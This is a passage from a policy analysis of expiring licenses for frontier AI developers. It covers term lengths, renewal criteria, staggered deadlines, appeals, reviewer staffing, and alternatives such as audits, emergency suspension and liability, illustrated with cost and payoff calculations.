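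An open-ended license creates less of this pressure, because the developer can look for a flaw and repair it without an expiry date approaching. The developer still has a motive to avoid bad news, since the authority could revoke the license if it learned of the flaw.

### Rival states

A refusal to renew a license stops only developers under the authority's jurisdiction. Suppose an American developer is six and a half months ahead of the best freely available models, about the gap Epoch AI measured for hacking ability. If its rivals kept up their pace, a three-month halt would use up nearly half of that lead, and a year's halt would leave the developer more than five months behind.

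Expiring licenses might not cause hoarding or racing. Egan points out that following a known path is much easier and cheaper than finding a new one, and if the leader stops, its followers have less to copy. American rules also reach some foreign developers indirectly. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. Those data centers now need an American license to serve large Chinese customers.

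Fear of foreign rivals could still undermine the license. A government will hesitate to refuse renewal if it believes that would give another country the lead, as it would if hospitals depended on the model. The developer would then have less reason to race against the expiry date, but also less reason to follow the rules. If the government did seem willing to refuse, the developer would want the largest possible lead before the decision.

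### How a renewable license could slow a race

A license could also reduce racing, because developers often hurry for fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10bn, and each can either run three months of safety tests or skip them. If both test, each earns $5bn. If only one skips, it gets to market first and earns $8bn, while the other earns $2bn. Skipping also exposes a developer to accidents and lawsuits with an expected cost of $1bn.

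| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $5bn | $2bn |
| Developer skips tests | $7bn | $4bn |

The table shows the developer's earnings. It earns $2bn more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $4bn each, although each would earn $5bn if both tested.

A renewable license changes this result if a violator expects to lose more than $2bn. In the earlier example of a developer with one year left on its license, the expected loss from non-renewal was $3.33bn if the authority refused to renew four in five of the violators it detected, but only $0.83bn if it refused one in five. The stronger threat would make both developers test. Each could also accept the delay, because it would know the other faced the same penalty.

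For this to work, licensees must be nearly sure of renewal if they comply and of refusal if they don't. Unpredictable refusals give even careful developers a reason to finish early, just as they made the $10bn cluster a poor investment. The authority must also license every serious competitor, because a third developer beyond its reach could skip the tests, take the $8bn and restart the race.

### When many licenses expire together

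If five frontier developers' licenses all expired on 31 December and the authority had one team that took two months over each application, the fifth developer would wait ten months for its answer. If the licenses expired at even intervals through the year, an application would arrive every 2.4 months, and the team could finish each one before the next arrived.

A shared expiration date also makes it harder to refuse renewal. Hospitals and banks that lose one provider can turn to another only if that one still has a license. If each of five licenses had an independent 10% chance of lapsing, the chance that all five lapsed would be 0.001%. If all five depended on the same understaffed office, or the same budget vote in Congress, that chance could be close to 10%.

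Officials may also make worse decisions under a deadline. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the data. A regulator with five AI license deadlines in the same week would be similarly tempted to approve applications before it finished reviewing them.

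Hoarding also gets worse if every licensee sees a 30% chance of interruption on the same date, because they all try to buy four extra months' supply of chips at once. Chip factories can't expand that quickly, so prices rise and the smallest companies go without.

For licenses built into chips, staggering the expiry dates helps a data center that serves customers but can hurt one running a large training run. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips on 30-day licenses, with no spares, and the regulator's signing office is down for three days. If the licenses expire evenly through the month, about 10,000 chips stop. A data center serving customers could manage with the other 90,000, but a training run that uses every chip would halt. If all the licenses expire on the same day, the outage has about a one-in-ten chance of covering that day and stopping every chip, and otherwise does no harm. Both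 arrangements stop 10,000 chips on average, but a developer in the middle of a large run would prefer the shared date because it makes a halt less likely.

### Two governments and one deadline

The H200s in Hong Kong needed permission from two governments. If each government independently renews its permission 90% of the time, supply continues 81% of the time. The chance that supply lasts through four renewals is then 43%, compared with 66% when one government decides alone. Under the assumptions of the stockpiling formula, the buyer should hold 3.4 months of stock instead of 2.4.

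Governments that bargain with each other do not decide independently. A shared deadline encourages both to wait, because each expects the other to offer more as the date gets closer. When negotiators finish with only days to spare, as the United States and China did in November 2026, a misunderstanding or a delayed signature could cause a lapse that neither government wanted.

Stockpiles can make such a deadline safer or more dangerous. If companies on both sides have four months of supplies, a short lapse does little harm and the negotiators can correct it. If only one side has them, its government can let the date pass and wait for the other to give in. Stockpiling can also alarm a rival, because a government that sees another country's companies rushing to import chips before a deadline can't easily tell whether they are worried about a lapse or know that one is coming. Its own companies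 then have reason to start buying too.

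## What terms and renewal rules would work best?

The length of an AI license should depend on the activity it covers, because a data center takes years to pay for itself, a training run lasts weeks or months, and developers replace their hosted models within months. The renewal rules need as much care as the length, because they determine whether licensees expect regulators to refuse violators and renew compliant companies' licenses.

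### What to license

Expiring licenses work best for hosted access, because access ends when the license lapses. They are least suited to model weights, because refusing to renew a license does not recover copies already handed over. For weights, drafters should instead require a single approval before each release or transfer.

The license could cover a model or the company behind it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to rules built around models, because developers now update a model's weights almost weekly. It would regulate the whole firm, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. The objection is a good one, because an authority that approved every weekly update would make about 50 decisions a year on a single model. The authority could instead license a company to offer frontier models and review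 only the large changes separately.

Defining a large change is harder. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Read literally, this would not cover a developer who made a model much better at hacking but served it through the same app. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria, and could close this gap by including rises in test scores above a set threshold.

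### How long each license should last

For a cluster, the first term should roughly match the payback time. The $10bn cluster in the earlier example earns $4bn a year for five years, and its owner discounts at 10%. Suppose the authority grants the owner a first term and can then choose to renew it for the rest of the five years.

| First term | Income during it, in today's money | Chance of renewal needed to break even |
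|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $3.6bn | 55% |
| 2 years | $6.9bn | 37% |
| 3 years | $9.9bn | 1% |
| 4 years | $12.7bn | none |

With a three-year first term, the owner almost recovers its money even if it expects the authority to refuse renewal. The authority loses some leverage over the existing cluster but keeps its leverage over growth, because the largest clusters grow so fast that a leading developer would ask for more capacity long before three years had passed. The authority could refuse the addition and leave the existing cluster running. It should require companies to apply before they build, or it will create more cases like SK Hynix's empty cleanroom.

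A training license should cover one run and last until that run ends. With no fixed expiry date to beat, the developer has no reason to start early. The authority could still intervene partway through if developers tested the system's capabilities at regular intervals during training, as Smith proposes.

For hosted access, one year seems about right. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and newer models by September, so a three-year license would cover many models that the authority had never considered at a renewal. With a six-month license, the licensee would be under review for almost half the term if each review took five people 12 weeks.

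Lawmakers can also put an expiry date on the licensing law itself, in a sunset clause. Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that two House members circulated in June, the transparency section would lapse after three years unless Congress reauthorized it. This would force Congress to reconsider rules that may have become outdated, but Congress has missed such deadlines. In autumn 2025, it let the information-sharing part of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 lapse for about six weeks. Drafters could instead require a public review and a vote by a certain date, and keep the law in force if the vote comes late.

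### What earns a renewal

The authority should publish its renewal criteria before the term starts and name the tests a licensee has to pass. Blenrep's makers and regulators had agreed on such a test in advance, which made the refusal to renew fairly quick.

Licensees should also submit evidence during the term. Operators of American research reactors used to submit a full safety report only at renewal, often 20 years after the last one. Many of these reactors are at universities, where a handful of staff or a single part-timer runs them, and the reports were often incomplete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024) describes how the agency repeatedly had to ask for missing information. The agency now requires an update at least every five years.

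Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside assessor would report on each very large developer at least every six months, so an official deciding on a one-year license would already have two reports and could focus on what had changed. Nuclear officials considered the same approach for research reactors in 2008 and adopted parts of it, along with lighter reviews for the smallest reactors.

Developers might hire the most lenient assessor they can find. Anthropic proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. The licensing authority should also pay the assessors from license fees.

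The rules should not punish a developer for finding a flaw. In the earlier example, a developer with ten weeks left on its license did better by skipping a safety test. If the authority extends the license of anyone who reports a flaw and has a credible plan to repair it, the developer loses nothing by testing. The extension should not apply to flaws that are dangerous to leave in place until the repair is done.

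Drug regulators have a related idea called adaptive licensing. Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a drug should start with a small group of patients and reach more as evidence accumulates. A hosted model could similarly go to vetted organizations first, then to businesses, then to the public, with a decision at each step. The provider can reverse any step, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

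### When the review runs late

Under the American timely-renewal rule, research reactors kept running through every delayed renewal, in some cases for many years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since changed the deadline, so facilities that still have fixed terms must apply two years before expiry, instead of 30 days, to be sure they can keep running.

If a developer with a one-year license gave four months' notice that it wanted to renew, the authority would have time for a 12-week review. If the authority had not decided by the expiry date, the developer could keep operating for up to 90 days but could not release a new model or add capacity. Customers would keep their service, and the restrictions would discourage the developer from dragging out the review. If the developer had withheld information, the license should expire on schedule.

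The drafter has to choose what happens to a license by default after 90 days. If the government has a separate emergency power, it can let the license continue for another short term. Without one, letting the license lapse is safer, although it makes an understaffed office much more dangerous to the industry.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

A licensing system needs someone who can refuse a license. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two plans that companies published in June. OpenAI's plan is closer to an audit than to a license because the evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one.

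Smith considers having the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency run licensing, and finds drawbacks in each. Commerce already tests frontier models, but it also negotiates over trade and investment, which is how SK Hynix's license became linked to two chip plants in New York. Energy has computing expertise in its national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency would have a clearer purpose but would need time to recruit.

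Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary alone would issue emergency orders against a model, after consulting a more specialized official who does not have to agree. A board with published votes would be harder for one politician to direct. But the FCC has a board, and that did not protect ABC, so specific criteria probably matter more than the number of people who apply them.

The bill's appeal procedure is fairly quick. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the order lapses within 45 days unless a final order replaces it. The government must show its evidence and bears the burden of proof. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can intervene until there is a final order, so a developer could be offline for longer than Anthropic was in June before a judge looked at the case.

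A refused renewal is usually less urgent, so the developer should be able to appeal to an independent panel before it has to shut anything down. Customers deserve a hearing on the wind-down, since they had no part in the violation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules for AI would be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure protects developers who object to a decision. That argument is much weaker if the law lets officials refuse approval on grounds as vague as "the public interest".

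### What a refused licensee must stop

A refusal should first stop growth, and then existing services on a timetable.

| Activity | Term | Stops at once | Stops later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large cluster | 3 years at first | New chips and frontier training | Use above the threshold, within 6 months |
| Training a frontier model | One run | The run (the developer keeps its saved work under seal) | Nothing |
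| Hosted access | 1 year | New customers and new models | Other service after 90 days, or 6 months for hospitals and similar users |
| Releasing weights | One approval per release | Further transfers | Use by known holders, if their chips can enforce it |

These periods are judgment calls and would need adjusting. A refusal for missing paperwork can follow the slow timetable, but a model that helps people make biological weapons should go offline the same day. An order under the FRONTIER Act could also restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access. It would normally extend to models trained largely on the restricted model's answers.

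A wind-down also makes the threat of refusal more believable. In the earlier example, renewing a violator's license carried an expected harm of $1bn, while shutting the model off would cost its users $3bn, so the authority would renew. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over a year, and a 90-day wind-down cuts the users' cost to $0.5bn. Refusal would then cost $0.5bn plus about $0.25bn in expected harm during the wind-down. The total of about $0.75bn is less than the $1bn expected from renewal, so an authority that weighs only these costs would refuse.

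### How many reviewers the authority needs

Five to ten American firms build frontier systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If ten firms each held one license for each of the four activities, the authority would have 40 to review. Suppose a review takes 300 staff-days and a reviewer works 220 days a year. Then

reviewers = reviews per year × 300 ÷ 220

| Terms | Reviews a year | Reviewers |
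|---|---|---|
| Six months for everything | 80 | about 110 |
| One year for everything | 40 | about 55 |
| Two years for everything | 20 | about 27 |
| The mixed schedule above | about 28 | about 39 |

The mixed schedule assumes that each firm trains one frontier model a year and that the firms together release or transfer weights five times a year. Reviewing two large changes to hosted models per firm each year, at 100 staff-days per review, would take another nine people.

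Finding 110 expert reviewers would be harder than paying them. At $400,000 each, they would cost $44m a year, which license fees could cover. But an authority that could hire only 40 would have to cut each review to about 109 staff-days or fall further behind every month.

Emergencies also pull reviewers away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended renewals for research reactors for several years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and delayed more renewals after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a crisis took away a third of the AI reviewers for six months, about 13 of the 40 licenses would miss their reviews with 110 reviewers and six-month license terms. On the mixed schedule, about five would.

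After the Three Mile Island pause, the commission issued many 20-year renewals within a short time. They began to expire in the late 1990s, just as the original 40-year licenses did, and the backlog returned. An AI authority that grants ten hosted-access licenses on the same day can avoid this by setting first terms of 12 to 21 months, each a month longer than the last. One-year terms after that will keep the expiry dates at least a month apart. The authority should draw lots for the longer first terms so that they don't become favors.

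### Discouraging hoarding without losing leverage

Licensees hoard less and invest more if compliance almost guarantees renewal. A law could presume renewal, but American broadcasting shows how easily this makes licenses permanent. The presumption should therefore end once the authority proves a violation from a published list, such as hiding an incident or skipping a required test. The licensee would then have to show why it should keep its license.

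An authority whose only penalty is refusing renewal will seldom use it. Milder penalties could include shortening the next term, barring new models for six months or capping the number of customers. In the earlier example, refusing renewal to one in five detected violators deterred violations worth up to $0.83bn when the license had one year left. If the other four receive a penalty that costs each of them $1bn at renewal, that limit rises to about $1.17bn.

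Limits on stockpiles work best when they are based on use. The authority could approve chips only for a data center that has the power to run them. Buyers of goods that get used up, such as magnets, need enough in reserve to last through the authority's usual delays.

### How the alternatives compare

An open-ended license with reopeners has no expiry date, but specified events trigger a new review. The United States moved close to this system for research reactors in January 2025, when their licenses stopped expiring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects to save a net $12m over 20 years, and a commenter in the *NRC Response to Public Comments* called permanent licenses with updates every five years a "good compromise". The system suits small reactors because their hazards are low and change slowly. It would also suit AI computing clusters, because inspectors can see most of the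 events that matter, such as a larger power supply or a new owner.

Reopeners are weaker for hosted models because a model can acquire a dangerous ability without any visible event, so somebody has to look for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held would have seven days to report it. An expiry date adds a review even if nobody has noticed a change.

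Emergency suspension is faster than non-renewal and works best on hosted access and on training runs in progress. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The danger must be imminent and capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn in damage, so a slow decline in a developer's safety practices would not meet the test.

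Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Under registration with regular audits, developers identify themselves and accept inspection but do not need approval. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this, in which large developers must renew a disclosure statement every year. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65m a year, which is a small sum for a company earning $2bn. The penalty for refusing an outside assessment would be up to $1m a day. Audits produce the same evidence as a renewal review without putting a data center's future at risk, so they are a good substitute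 for expiring licenses for clusters. They are also useful for training runs below the licensing threshold.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. It is most useful for published weights, which no authority can recall, because the developer has to consider lawsuits before releasing them. How well it deters depends on how much the developer can pay. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a $100bn accident, a company worth $10bn could lose at most $10bn, so it would count the expected harm as $0.1bn instead of $1bn. The largest developers are worth enough to pay the full $100bn, if a victim can prove that the model caused the harm.

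A license can weaken liability if companies can use it as a defense. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, says compliance with federal rules should create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except those over willful misconduct. That may persuade more firms to become assessors, but it would also make the threat of losing their license their main reason to be careful.

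| Activity | Strongest instrument | What an expiring license adds |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large cluster | Long or open-ended license with reopeners, plus audits | Little |
| Training a frontier model | One license per run, plus emergency power | Little, if testing continues during the run |
| Hosted access | One-year license, plus emergency power | A regular review and a credible penalty |
| Releasing weights | One approval before release, plus liability | Almost nothing without special chips |

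These instruments can work together. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combines permits based on private audits with hardware monitoring, liability reform and emergency powers.

### The case against licensing of any length

Some critics would not license AI at all. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules, so governments should start by requiring transparency, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Uncertainty about the risks strengthens this argument. The Carnegie Endowment says that reducing this uncertainty is perhaps a regulator's main task for now, and audits and incident reports can do that without a license. If the available tests cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, renewal decisions will be arbitrary even if the law is well drafted.

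But transparency does not let anyone stop a model that the reports show to be dangerous. A government could begin with registration and audits, add an emergency power, and require licenses for hosted access once tests can reliably measure particular dangers. The risk of waiting is that a serious accident happens before licensing begins.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers the objection that licensing would protect the largest companies by arguing that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what frontier development costs. Spending thresholds also help by reducing the burden on smaller developers. The Center for AI Policy would exempt developers that spend less than $1bn on training, and the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessments only of companies that have spent at least $10bn on AI development in three years.

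High thresholds can reduce safety. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise this number but not lower it. If training methods keep improving at the rate given earlier, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many. The developer would then not need a license, so the length of the license term would make no difference.
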